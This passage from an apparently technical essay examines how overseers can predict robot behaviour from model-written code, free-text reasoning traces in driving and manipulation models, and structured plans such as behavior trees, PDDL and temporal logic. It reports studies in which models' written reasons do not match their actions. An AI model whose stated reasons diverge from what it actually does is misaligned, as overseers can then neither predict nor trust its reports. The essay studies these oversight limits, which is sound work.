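Alternatives can also disappear when a system combines several programs. The agent that Fu and colleagues built on CaP-X collects nine candidate programs at each turn, either all from one model or three from each of three models. Another model call merges them into the program that runs. If eight candidates lifted a pan by its handle and one by its rim, the merged program would still contain only one way of lifting it. An overseer might want to know about the disagreement, since it suggests that the choice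 was uncertain.

Saving the rejected candidates, earlier versions and stated reasons alongside the program takes little effort. But a stated reason may not be the one that led to the code, as the doubtful "thoughts" stored by MLES suggested. Overseers can also often manage without reasons. For example, they can rule out that the robot will touch the stove if they know where it will move.

### Faults that don't appear in the text

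Even a careful reader with the full program will miss some faults, because they arise when the code runs on a particular robot with a particular object. *RoboInspector* (Ying, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested generated robot programs across 216 combinations of task, instruction and language model, with 50 attempts at each, and identified four types of failure based on what went wrong. The last column of this table adds a judgment about what a reader could notice.

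| Failure type | What goes wrong | Could a reader spot it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | The output contains forbidden import statements or stray explanations, so it doesn't run | Yes, and so could a simple automatic check |
| Disorder | The steps are in the wrong order, such as opening the gripper before it reaches the bin | Yes, if the reader thinks through the task |
| Infeasible | The program sends the arm to an object that the cameras can see but the arm can't reach | Only with the object's position and the arm's limits at hand |
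| Badpose | The gripper reaches the right place at the wrong angle and knocks or damages the object | Rarely, since it depends on the shapes of the gripper and the object |

A sensible program can still fail, as the task of opening a wine bottle shows. The gripper consistently reached its planned position near the cap, but usually at an angle that didn't line up with the cap. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the motion-planning software, which treats the gripper and the bottle as points. The average success rate on this task was 14% with the briefest instructions and only 27% with instructions that also stated the purpose and the physical limits.

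More detailed instructions mainly removed failures other than Badpose. Disorder became rarer when the instruction gave a purpose, and once it also described the limits of the workspace, Badpose was the main cause of the remaining failures. This weakens the case for reading the code as a safeguard, because the faults that are easiest to see in the text are also the easiest to prevent by other means.

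The models in that study, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to DeepSeek-V3, are old, and their success rates are a poor guide to how current models perform. But faults that can't be seen in the code still occur. In AMP1's trials on real robot arms in late 2026, most problems came from collisions with the table, the walls of a bin or the robot itself. Bagherieh and colleagues attribute them to imperfect camera calibration and a simplified model of the robot that left out camera mounts and cables. Nobody could find that omission by reading the program. The AI model succeeded in 94 of 108 trials when any error that interrupted the arm ended the attempt, and in 104 when it could clear the error and try again.

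Software can do part of this work. AMP1 rejects motions that are unreachable or too fast, and URAI plans every stage of a motion before it starts and can return the plan without moving the robot. Such checks catch most of what Ying and colleagues call Infeasible. To catch a gripper at the wrong angle, someone needs to simulate the motion or use a tool such as RoboCritics, which checks the motion itself for faults. Ying and colleagues raised success by up to 35% by giving the model its failed program with a description of the fault, but that helps only after the robot has failed.

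### Decisions made while the robot runs

All of these limits apply to cases where a program exists before the robot moves. In several systems from late 2026, the model makes decisions throughout the task, so the overseer cannot read the most important choices in advance.

URAI divides the work between two agents. A programming agent writes the tools beforehand. During the task, an execution agent looks at the camera images, chooses a tool, and selects the point in the image where the tool should act. The tool carries out a complete motion, such as approaching a block, grasping it, moving it and letting go. The execution agent then reads the result and chooses again.

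To find out how much these later choices matter, Ge and colleagues had the model write a single program in advance. The model could first inspect the scene, measure distances and try the tools in dry runs. The program called the same tools and ran without the model. It could take new measurements and branch on the results, but it could handle only the cases it had code for. These programs succeeded in 12 of 50 episodes (24%), compared with 28 of 50 (56%) when the model chose its next step after each call.

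The sample is small, with two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each run for five episodes on each of five simulated tasks. That is too few to establish a difference on any single task. Much of the gap comes from one task, in which the robot swaps two blocks and presses a button after each move. Without that task, the programs succeeded in 11 of 40 episodes and the models that kept deciding succeeded in 19 of 40. But the direction is consistent, since only the model that kept deciding succeeded in 17 of the 50 matched pairs, and only the program succeeded in one.

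Before a URAI robot moves, an overseer can read the code for its tools, the guidance on using them, and the task instruction. The overseer can then rule out motions that no tool can produce, but can't tell which block the robot will pick up first or whether it will use a given tool, because the model has not yet selected those actions.

In Agent as Policy, even less is fixed in advance. The robot interface has only seven commands, including ones for taking pictures, moving the arm and opening the gripper. The agent decides when to look, where to move and how to recover from mistakes, and it writes code when it needs to. Jia and colleagues examined the programs from 65 runs and found that these programs mainly did geometry, grouped robot commands or drew reference points on camera images. In one run, a program calculated where the arm should go to insert a pin, and the agent sent the arm there.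 Feedback from the arm showed that it had missed the target, so the agent adjusted the position and carried on. Someone who read the program would understand the calculation but would not find the agent's decision to adjust and continue.

Jia and colleagues also compared their agent with ASPIRE, a system that writes a program, repairs it in simulation and on the real robot, and then freezes it. Both systems used GPT-6 Astra.

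| Task | ASPIRE, in simulation | ASPIRE, frozen program on real robot | Agent as Policy on real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling two pairs of parts | 25 of 25 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Assembling four pairs of parts | 20 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Building a pyramid of blocks | 25 of 25 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The frozen program for the pyramid was complete and readable and had a perfect record in simulation, as an overseer would want, but it failed nine times out of ten on the robot. Jia and colleagues adapted ASPIRE to their robot themselves, and its developers might have got better results.

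AMP1 gives an overseer more to read than URAI does, but most of it appears during the task. At each turn, the model writes Python, including the gripper's path, and decides what to do next after seeing the result. Episodes with Claude Opus 5.5 averaged about 35 model calls. An overseer who wanted to approve everything would have to read dozens of code fragments, many of which only measure something. URAI needs between 3.5 and 10 motion calls per episode, depending on the model, so approving each one is more realistic.

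For predicting a robot's next action, reading one call at a time may well be better than reading a complete program, although it doesn't help an overseer judge everything the robot could do later. In a program written beforehand, the target of a grasp is often a variable. When URAI's agent makes a call, the target is a point in a picture that the overseer can also look at, and a dry run shows the planned motion. The overseer also has time to look, because successful AMP1 trials on real robots took 280 seconds on average and the arm was moving for only 69 of them. Faster models will shorten the pauses.

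If nobody approves the calls as they happen, a log at least lets someone reconstruct them later. URAI's simulated tests logged every command, and Ge and colleagues checked the logs for rule violations. Such a log helps people find a fault after the robot has dropped something, but it can't prevent the drop.

Some of these decisions may return to code that people can review in advance. Bagherieh and colleagues gave AMP1 a memory that lasted from one episode to the next and let it practice 42 simulated tasks. After two rounds of practice, the memories for 39 of the tasks contained code that later episodes could reuse. The success rate eventually reached 84.1%, and it was still 81.0% when the memory could hold only code. Developers could therefore require a robot to save what it learns as code, and have someone review the changes between runs, without losing much performance. The reviewer would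 have to read the comments too, because the agent that could save only code put its notes there.

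## Free-text plans and reasons, and whether the robot follows them

An overseer can't read a model's decisions in advance if the model makes them while the robot is running, but the model can write down what it is about to do and why. Many recent VLAs do this before each movement. Such a reasoning VLA takes in the camera images, writes a text trace (often called a chain of thought), and then outputs the motion. For example, a driving model might write that it will move right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of the lane. Anyone can understand that sentence, but the car may move right for another reason, or not move right at all.

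### Two routes from the image to the movement

Call the observation $o$, the text trace $z$ and the action $a$. The policy then splits into two factors:

$$p(a, z \mid o) = p(a \mid z, o)\; p(z \mid o)$$

The model first writes a text and then chooses an action. As with the planner and controller described earlier, the second step also receives the images, so the action need not depend on the text. The formula allows any degree of dependence, from $p(a \mid z, o) = p(a \mid z)$, where the action depends only on the text, to $p(a \mid z, o) = p(a \mid o)$, where the robot would move the same way whatever the text was.

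Ordinary training doesn't determine whether a robot's actions depend on its text. For example, when a person in the training data steers around a truck, the accompanying text mentions the truck, so the image, text and action all agree. A network that predicts the action directly from the image can do as well on such data as one that uses the text.

The bypass shouldn't be closed completely, because "move right" doesn't determine a path, and a car steered by those words alone would be driving without seeing the road. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that text is too coarse for motor control, since one written step can span many movements. Their model reasons in vectors that it never turns into text. It completed 26% and 40% more subtasks than π0.5 on two real robots, but it gives an overseer nothing to read. For models that do write text,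 it is reasonable to require that the text determine whatever it mentions, such as whether to stop or which cup to take, and that the images determine the rest.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance. Writing about the scene might make a model drive better even if the particular words don't affect any particular turn. Conversely, a kitchen robot could write that a full cup is empty and pick it up for that reason, in which case its reasoning would be faithful but not functional.

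### Changing the text, or checking that it fits

Foutter and colleagues give a precise form to the direct test of faithfulness, in which a researcher changes the text and watches the movement. They state it for a driving model whose trace has three stages: a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification ($z_2$) and a decision such as "lane keeping" or "turn right" ($z_3$). In the ideal case these form a chain, in which each stage depends only on the one before it and the action depends only on the decision. If a researcher overwrites the justification with a new one, $j$, a faithful policy must satisfy

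$$P\big(a \mid o, z_1, do(z_2 = j)\big) = \sum_{d} P(a \mid d)\, P(d \mid j)$$

The $do$ on the left marks the overwriting, and the sum on the right runs over the possible decisions $d$. The decision follows from the new justification and the action follows from the decision, so the images cannot restore the original action. Likewise, if the researcher changes the decision itself from "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car has to turn right. Since no working car could ignore the images entirely, experimenters usually test only whether the path shifts in the stated direction, and by how much.

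This test requires access to the model between writing and acting. A weaker test needs only a record of what the model saw, wrote and did. Foutter and colleagues check five pairs and multiply the results:

$$F = R(o, z_1)\; R(z_1, z_2)\; R(z_2, z_3)\; R(z_3, a)\; R(z_2, a)$$

Each $R$ is 1 if the two items are consistent and 0 if they aren't, so one contradiction makes the product 0. The first four factors follow the chain from the image to the path. The fifth compares the path directly with the justification, which catches cases where the justification is the need to slow for a cyclist, the decision is a vague "lane keeping", and the car then speeds up in its lane.

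If the action really does come from the text through this chain, every link holds, and the policy passes all five checks, provided the judge makes no mistakes. But an unfaithful policy can also pass. A model can work out its path from the image and separately write a sensible text about the same image, and the two will usually agree because they concern the same road. In the same way, a passenger can describe a drive accurately without steering. A failed check is therefore evidence that the action didn't come from the text, but passing all five doesn't show that it did.

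Real models can pass the weak test and fail the strong one. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) examines AutoVLA, a driving model that writes its reasons before it produces a path. On one dataset, when its text committed to left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. Replacing its decision sentence with one from a different scene moved the path an average of about one centimeter more than paraphrasing the original did. Deleting the text moved the path 45 centimeters more than paraphrasing did, so AutoVLA seems to need some text in that position, but the content of the text seems to matter little. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could account for both the text and the path.

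Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, tested three models and found that ORION's text matched its changes of speed best. They took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. This shortened the distance the car planned to cover in three seconds by 0.44 meters on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 meters, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.85 meters.

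### One driving model, several verdicts

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing the reasoning from driving models barely changed their plans, while removing information about the car's own motion and route changed them a great deal. It proposed that the reasoning is a byproduct of training. In 2026, several groups tested Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia driving model that writes a one-sentence reason and was trained with reinforcement learning specifically to act in line with its text. The groups disagree about how much the text matters.

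Nguyen and colleagues found that Alpamayo's text strongly affected its driving. On an empty simulated road, they wrote a nonexistent car into the text, and after six seconds the vehicle was 20 meters behind where it would otherwise have been. Text about accelerating slightly lengthened the planned distance, as expected. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found no measurable effect. It supplied reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration in the same scene, and the paths were nearly identical whenever the model had either its cameras or a record of its recent motion. Manalu and colleagues found an intermediate effect. Reversing the stated decision moved the path 0.64 meters more than paraphrasing it did, about a fifth of the change from blanking the cameras.

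The settings explain at least part of this. Nguyen and colleagues used a simulator whose images look unlike the real roads on which Alpamayo trained, so they regard their effect sizes as upper bounds. The text also seems to matter most when the images are least decisive. On an empty road, the text is the only sign of an obstacle. When they put an obstacle on the road and inserted text saying the way was clear, the result depended on how conspicuous the obstacle was. The car still stopped for a vehicle filling its lane, but it hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials, although it always stopped when Alpamayo generated its own text.

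Nguyen and colleagues point out that this creates a dilemma for developers. If the text really influences how the car drives, a mistake in the text can cause a driving mistake. If it has little influence, such mistakes are harmless, but the overseer learns little by reading it.

Alpamayo's text seems to have especially little influence on speed. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) placed a stopped vehicle 8 meters ahead of the car in a simulator and turned it from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of texts with a decision to stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, yet the distance the car planned to travel changed by only 0.41 meters. Turning the vehicle also changes the image, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the text, but on recorded drives, swapping the text also affected forward motion less than any other change they tried. The planned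 distance depended mainly on how fast the car had been going.

Alpamayo's text reflects changes in the scene more reliably than its planned path does. Manalu and colleagues erased from the camera images the object that Alpamayo had given as its reason. The new text never referred to the missing object, but the path didn't always change to match the text. In one case, the model had originally given a stopped truck as its reason for moving right. After the truck was erased, it wrote that it would move left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but planned almost the same path as before. They also report that, in unedited scenes, Alpamayo's path ended on the side its text named in only 71 of 155 cases. That figure is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because on a right-hand bend, a car that shifts left within its lane still ends up to the right of where it started.

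An overseer may be able to improve the robot's behavior by improving its text. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, built a second model that checks the text as Alpamayo generates it and steers the wording away from likely errors. The share of texts that an AI judge rated correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. On the 300 simulated drives where Alpamayo had strayed furthest from the recorded route, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Part of the benefit may come from added caution, since the steered texts mentioned braking more than twice as often.

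The same method did not improve a robot arm's performance. DeepThinkVLA, a model for handling objects, often writes that it is holding something when it isn't. With steering, its statements about what it was holding were correct 90% of the time instead of 69%, but its success rate stayed at about 78%. In a further test of 100 episodes, it succeeded in 86% with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text, but these differences could be due to chance. When it wrote that it would close or open the gripper, the gripper moved that way 9% of the time, the opposite way 15% of the time, and otherwise hardly at all. The gripper may have stayed still because the arm was often still on its way to the object, but it is harder to explain why it moved the wrong way more often than the right way.

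In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) showed that DeepThinkVLA uses the text it writes. They gave the model instructions that named the wrong object, such as turning on the cream cheese box instead of the stove, and its success rate fell from 97.3% to 11.5%. When they kept the wrong instruction but inserted the text that the model writes for the correct one, success rose to 59.3%. They had predicted a nearly full recovery, but the partial recovery occurred on all ten tasks.

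The two results are consistent because the text supplied missing information in only one of them. Trinh and colleagues used ten tasks that share one scene, so the images couldn't show which task was meant, and only the inserted text named the right object. In the experiments by Karnik and colleagues, the instruction was already correct, so the text could add little. An overseer may therefore be able to change which object the robot reaches for by editing a text trace, but can't rely on such edits to change when it closes its fingers.

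### Rewarding consistency, and choosing movements that match

If training doesn't make a model follow its text, developers can try rewarding it for doing so. Foutter and colleagues first checked whether explanations improve when driving does. They compared a version of Alpamayo that had only imitated examples with one that had gone through reinforcement learning. For 200 driving samples, an annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fit the scene. The team also measured which version's planned path was closer to the human driver's. The reinforcement-learning version's path improved most reliably where its text was also better. But it also improved in cases where both texts misdescribed the scene, and in cases where the imitation-only version had the better text. The pattern is rough because the 200 samples were split into several categories, but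 it gives no reason to expect explanations to improve just because driving does.

They then built Pinocchio, a fairly small vision-language model that estimates whether each of the five pairs is consistent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled 40,000 driving traces for it to learn from, including some with deliberately planted contradictions. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. Pinocchio's estimates $c(u,v)$ then became part of the reward for training a driving model:

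$$-\,\text{ADE}(a, a^\star) + \sum_{(u,v)} \lambda_{u,v} \log c(u,v)$$

ADE is the average distance between the planned path $a$ and the human driver's path $a^\star$, and the weights $\lambda$ set how much consistency counts. The logarithm makes a blatant contradiction very costly. This table gives the results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a country absent from the training data:

| Training | Passed all five checks | Average path error (m) |
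|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Plus a reward for path accuracy | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Plus a reward for matching an expert's reasons | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Plus rewards for path accuracy and Pinocchio's checks | 61.4% | 4.32 |

Foutter and colleagues report these results as faithfulness gains of 4% and 18%, which are the percentage-point differences between the last row and the two above it. The gains came with a path error about 4% larger than with the reward for accuracy alone. Gemini both labeled Pinocchio's training data and judged these results, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to match Gemini's judgments. More seriously, the gains are on the weaker test, as the team didn't overwrite the trained model's text to see whether the car would follow.

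Gemini painted hazards, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist, into 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio recognized the hazard and reacted to it for the stated reason in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. This is the 1.6-fold improvement reported in the paper's summary, but it amounts to roughly five scenes against three. The new model's path responded suitably to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes and its text in only 18.2%, so in some scenes the car reacted to a danger that its text failed to address.

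Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, left the model as it was and filtered its movements instead. Their robot arm's written plans were nearly always right. What went wrong was the movement, as when the plan was to pick up the soup and the arm took the cream cheese. Their method, SEAL, works in a loop:

1. The model writes the next step of its plan.
2. It proposes up to ten different sequences of movements for that step.
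3. A simulator plays each one forward to the point where the model would write again.
4. GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

SEAL succeeded 94% to 97% of the time on familiar tasks. On new combinations of skills the model had already learned, it beat the other methods by up to 15 percentage points. With an unfamiliar background and camera angle, its success rate fell to 45%, still more than 17 points above the next-best method.

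All of this took place in simulation, and SEAL made its predictions with copies of the simulator the robot was acting in, so they were about as good as predictions can be. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital replica. GPT-4o also compares only the start and end of a sequence, so a sequence in which the arm knocked over a glass on its way to the soup could still pass if the final image looked right.

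Wu and colleagues call the match between plan and outcome "faithfulness", though a match doesn't show what caused the outcome. It may still be enough for predicting the robot's next action. A closer match makes the plan a better guide to what will happen, and an overseer who objects to the plan can stop the robot before it moves. But SEAL doesn't check whether the plan is good, so it also makes the robot better at carrying out bad plans.

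### Forcing the decision through named concepts

CW-Net, which researchers from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published in *Nature* in September 2026, is designed to restrict the bypass. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes a module in the middle of a car's planning network that translates the network's internal state into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The final part of the planner has to use those concepts to choose a path, and the driver sees the same concepts on a display. The module learned them from 130 million labeled examples of driving scenes, and also learned to imitate existing planners so that the car would drive as well as before. Tomov, one of CW-Net's developers, puts the difference in driving performance at less than 1% in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026).

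The team tested CW-Net on a real robotaxi with a safety driver at the wheel. In one test, Tomov recounts, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the car stopped in the same place after the researchers removed it. The display indicated that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle. There was no such vehicle, but the explanation was faithful to the planner, which was all that mattered for predicting where the car would stop next.

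In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, and the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. CW-Net's concepts showed that it hadn't, and the driver became more cautious. MIT News writes that the model was not properly set up to detect the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, while Tomov writes that the car did detect the cyclist but the planner didn't base its decisions on this. Both agree that a backup braking system stopped the car. That system was separate from the experimental planner, so the concepts could show that the planner wasn't responsible for the stop, but they didn't cover what caused it.

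The researchers also ran larger online studies in which non-experts watched real driving situations from Las Vegas. The explanations made them better at predicting what the car would do, which is direct evidence of simulatability. The experiments on text traces described above collected no such evidence because they tested models, not readers. The evidence is still early. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the project has covered few scenarios and one type of planner, and that drivers needed time to understand the probabilities on the display.

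The tradeoff is that CW-Net can explain the car's behavior only with a fixed list of concepts. If the list has no concept for a mattress falling off a truck, CW-Net can't output that as the reason, whereas a model that writes free text can.

### What free text adds to code, and what it lacks

Free text can include what code usually leaves out, such as the reason for not aiming at the banana's exact center, or a judgment that a wooden bowl doesn't count as organic. The care worker can read it and reply in the same language. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier robot-arm experiment in which rewriting the text based on human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

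But words don't have the fixed meaning that code has. A program would give the target speed as a number. To compare texts with driving, Nguyen and colleagues had to decide what "maintain speed" means. They decided that above 5 meters per second it could mean holding the speed or increasing it, and that below 5 it meant speeding up, since a car that has just set off still has to reach its normal speed. This is a sensible reading, but another overseer might expect a car passing a school at 3 meters per second to stay at that speed.

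Free text is also incomplete in ways a reader can't detect. Unlike the cup program, a free-text plan doesn't rule out actions it doesn't mention. Free-text reasons can also leave out causes. Alpamayo's reasons mention trucks, traffic lights and bends in the road, but the car's speed over the last few seconds has a larger effect on how far it plans to go.

A true description of a robot's behavior can omit what its overseer most needs to know. In 24 simulated scenes from Cercola and colleagues, Alpamayo had to brake to avoid a car that had stopped ahead. It slowed by about 2 meters per second compared with drives in which the other car kept moving, but it hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24 scenes. "Slowing down for the stopped car" would have been a fair description, but an overseer could not have learned from it whether Alpamayo was braking hard enough.

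## Structured plans: behavior trees, planning languages and temporal logic

A structured plan avoids the ambiguity of phrases like "maintain speed" because every symbol has a defined meaning, but the reader has to learn the notation. Language models now write plans in all the common notations, so an overseer may have to approve a behavior tree or logic formula that no engineer wrote. *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* (Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf, 2026) lists systems that turn instructions into behavior trees with small, specially trained language models, and others that translate English into temporal logic.

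### Behavior trees

Here again is the tree for "Put the cup in the sink unless it is full":

```
Sequence
    Action: detect cup
    Fallback
        Sequence
            Condition: cup is full
            Action: say "The cup is full"
        Sequence
            Action: pick up cup
            Action: place cup in sink
```

The software runs the tree by sending a signal called a tick to the top node at regular intervals. Each node passes the tick down to its children and returns one of three values to its parent: Success, Failure or Running. A condition returns Success or Failure at once, while an action returns Running until it finishes. A Sequence stops at the first child that returns Failure or Running, and a Fallback stops at the first child that returns Success or Running.

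With an empty cup, a run goes like this:

1. On the first tick, "detect cup" returns Success, so the top Sequence ticks the Fallback.
2. "Cup is full" returns Failure. Its Sequence therefore fails without ticking "say", and the Fallback tries its other child.
3. "Pick up cup" starts the arm and returns Running, which travels up to the top node and ends the tick.
4. Later ticks follow the same path until the gripper holds the cup. "Pick up cup" then returns Success and "place cup in sink" returns Running.
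5. When the cup is in the sink, "place cup in sink" returns Success, and so does every node above it.

Because each tick starts from the top, the robot keeps checking its conditions. If someone fills the cup while the arm is on its way, "cup is full" returns Success on the next tick, and the robot stops reaching and makes its announcement. For the same reason, "pick up cup" receives another tick while the robot is already carrying the cup. Whether the robot tries to grasp it again depends on how the programmer wrote that action and on whether the Sequence remembers which children have finished. *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that software libraries differ in what these nodes mean. A reader therefore has to know which library runs the tree.

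A reader can quickly check what the robot tries first, what it tries if that fails, and which of two branches has priority, since the earlier one does. Reading gets hard when branches undo each other's work. Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, give an example with a robot that delivers cubes. Adapted to a mobile robot and the cup, it looks like this:

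```
Fallback
    Condition: cup is in the sink
    Sequence
        Fallback
            Condition: robot is at the sink
            Action: drive to the sink
        Fallback
            Condition: cup is in the gripper
            Action: fetch the cup
        Action: put the cup down
```

Every line is sensible, but the robot never finishes. It drives to the sink, has no cup, and leaves to fetch one. As soon as it leaves, the condition "robot is at the sink" fails, so it turns back. To find the problem, the reader has to notice that an action in one branch makes a condition in another branch false. Swapping the two inner Fallbacks fixes it.

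### State machines

A state machine lists the states a robot can be in and the events that move it from one to another. *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (2022) describes state machines as the usual choice for modeling robot behavior for decades. The cup instruction needs six transitions:

```
Looking     -- cup found -->        Checking
Checking    -- cup is full -->      Announcing
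Checking    -- cup is not full -->  Picking
Announcing  -- finished -->         Done
Picking     -- cup in gripper -->   Placing
Placing     -- cup in sink -->      Done
```

Only one transition leads to Picking, and it requires a cup that is not full. A reader can check this in seconds, and can also see that a broken loudspeaker would leave the robot stuck in Announcing instead of sending it to pick up a full cup. Iovino and colleagues argue that an operator can follow a running state machine more easily than a tree, because the transitions out of the current state show everything that can happen next. In a tree, any tick can send the robot to a different branch. They expect operators to need more training for trees, although software that colors the active nodes helps. Their argument is reasonable, but they didn't test it on operators.

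The six transitions don't cover a dropped cup or a low battery, and a state machine that handles such events soon needs many more. Iovino and colleagues drew one for a robot that drives to a cube, picks it up, drives on and puts it down. The simplest version had 4 transitions, and the version that could recover from failures had 18. Letting the robot interrupt the task at any point to recharge raised the number to 25.

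They also estimated how the drawings grow with the number of skills $M$. In their standard designs, a tree has about $7M - 1$ boxes and lines. A state machine that can recover from failures has about

$$5M + 4 + K(M - 1)$$

where $K$ is the number of skills, such as recharging, that can interrupt any other. For ten skills, the tree has about 69 elements. The state machine has 54 if nothing can interrupt, 72 if two skills can, and 99 if five can. So the state machine is actually the smaller drawing until interruptions accumulate. Changing their priority is also harder in a state machine. To make an emergency shutdown take precedence over recharging, a designer swaps two branches of the tree, but has to edit every state of the machine.

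### Planning languages

In a planning language, the author describes what each action requires and what it changes, and a search program called a planner works out the order. The best-known such language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Picking up a cup could look like this:

```
(:action pick-up
    :parameters (?c - cup)
    :precondition (and (hand-empty) (on-counter ?c) (not (full ?c)))
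    :effect (and (holding ?c) (not (hand-empty)) (not (on-counter ?c))))
```

The precondition is that the gripper is empty and that cup `?c` is on the counter and not full. The effect is that the robot holds the cup, so that the gripper is no longer empty and the cup no longer on the counter. If another action, `put-in-sink`, requires `holding`, the planner can link the two. For the goal of having the cup in the sink, it produces a plan of two lines:

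```
(pick-up cup1)
(put-in-sink cup1)
```

A reader can check a finished plan quickly by going through it line by line and checking that each precondition holds by then. Predicting what the planner will do in other situations is much harder. Suppose the list of actions also includes `empty-cup`, whose effect is that the cup is no longer full. Given a full cup, the planner will put `empty-cup` first, and the robot will pour someone's coffee away. Anyone who had read only the definition of `pick-up` would have expected the robot to leave full cups alone. The extra step does appear in the plan, so a reader can see it before the robot moves.

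Another trap is that classical PDDL treats any fact absent from the description of the starting situation as false. If nobody has looked into the cup, `(full cup1)` is absent, so the planner proceeds as if the cup isn't full. A more careful author would require a positive fact, such as `(checked-not-full ?c)`.

Classical PDDL also assumes that actions succeed, so another component, often a behavior tree, has to detect failures such as a missed grasp. Ghzouli and colleagues mention PlanSys2, a planning system that runs PDDL plans through behavior trees. Iovino and colleagues describe planners that build the tree directly from preconditions and effects, working backward from the goal. These planners have to order the preconditions correctly, or the robot drives back and forth like the one above.

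### Temporal logic

A temporal-logic formula gives no steps at all. It states what must hold over a whole run, mainly with two operators: $\mathbf{G}$ for "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ for "eventually". One possible formula for the cup is

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{full} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{holding}) \;\wedge\; (\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{full} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{in sink})$$

In plain English, the formula says "At every moment, if the cup is full, the robot is not holding it; and if the cup is never full, it is eventually in the sink." Software can search for a controller that satisfies the formula or check whether an existing plan does.

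A rule with a single operator, like the first half, is quick to read and covers every possible run, so it suits judging everything the robot could do. But readers can easily assume that a formula requires more than it does. A robot that never moves satisfies the first half. The second half sets no deadline, so a robot that takes a week to clear an empty cup complies. The formula neither requires the robot to announce a full cup nor forbids it to pour the coffee away. And if a person fills the cup while the robot is holding it, the robot violates the first half through no action of its own.

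Formulas with nested operators are harder to read. $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\text{charging}$ means that however long the robot has been running, it will charge again later. $\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}\,\text{charging}$ means that at some point the robot starts charging and never stops. A robot that works all day and charges every night satisfies only the first formula, but a tired reader could easily approve the second by mistake. *Languages for Specifying Missions of Robotic Applications* calls such logics very intricate and difficult to use. Signal temporal logic, a related language, adds numbers and deadlines, and researchers have tested how well people can read it.

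### What the notations take for granted

All four versions of the cup plan, including the tree, leave the meaning of "full" and of the skills to software that the reader doesn't see. In the tree, "pick up cup" returns Success when its own code registers a success. If it does so wrongly, the robot goes to the sink and performs the release without the cup, and the whole tree still returns Success.

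A designer can show some of this by splitting an action into smaller nodes, but the tree grows. Ghzouli and colleagues surveyed 34 people who use behavior trees in robotics, and 84% of those who answered the question found it hard to decide how much detail to include. One wrote that very detailed trees become fragmented and obscure. At a car manufacturer where the researchers tried out behavior trees, even a short task with a few alternatives produced a very large number of branches. Developers of code policies face the same choice about detail with primitives.

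### What practitioners report and what newcomers understand

In the first part of the study by Ghzouli and colleagues, one of the researchers visited a team at the car manufacturer in Sweden once a week for three months to help it control a parts-handling robot with a behavior tree. The team had been using a planner combined with state machines. Its safety expert had found the planner's logic hard to follow, which made it difficult to discuss risks with other teams. The expert said the tree let people add the requirements of operators and safety staff early on.

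In the survey that followed, 72% of those who answered said behavior trees improved people's understanding of what the robot does and why, 17% reported no effect, and 10% (three people) reported a negative effect. Only one respondent considered state machines clearer, and gave no reason. Another said stakeholders were more familiar with state machines, and two wrote that ticks take time to understand. Respondents disagreed about whether trees help people with less technical knowledge. One had seen such people appreciate the diagram, while another found that the diagram helped only in talking to other developers.

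These answers describe the respondents' experience with behavior trees. The survey didn't test whether they could look at a tree and predict what the robot would do next. It also excluded people who had never used behavior trees, and those who tried them and gave up were probably less likely to answer. Two thirds of the respondents didn't use planning algorithms to generate or modify their trees, and only one mentioned using a language model for this. Most of the answers therefore concern trees that people wrote themselves, and an overseer who receives a tree from an AI model may find it harder to understand.

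Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2021), in *Improving HRI through Robot Architecture Transparency*, measured understanding in an online study of 81 people aimed at users without technical training. They cite their own work from 2020, in which such users found state machines incomprehensible and only about a third could detect errors caused by how the state machine worked. They therefore designed something simpler than a state machine or a behavior tree. Their simulated robot carried out one behavior at a time, and each behavior had an action and the conditions that triggered it, such as a person being visible.

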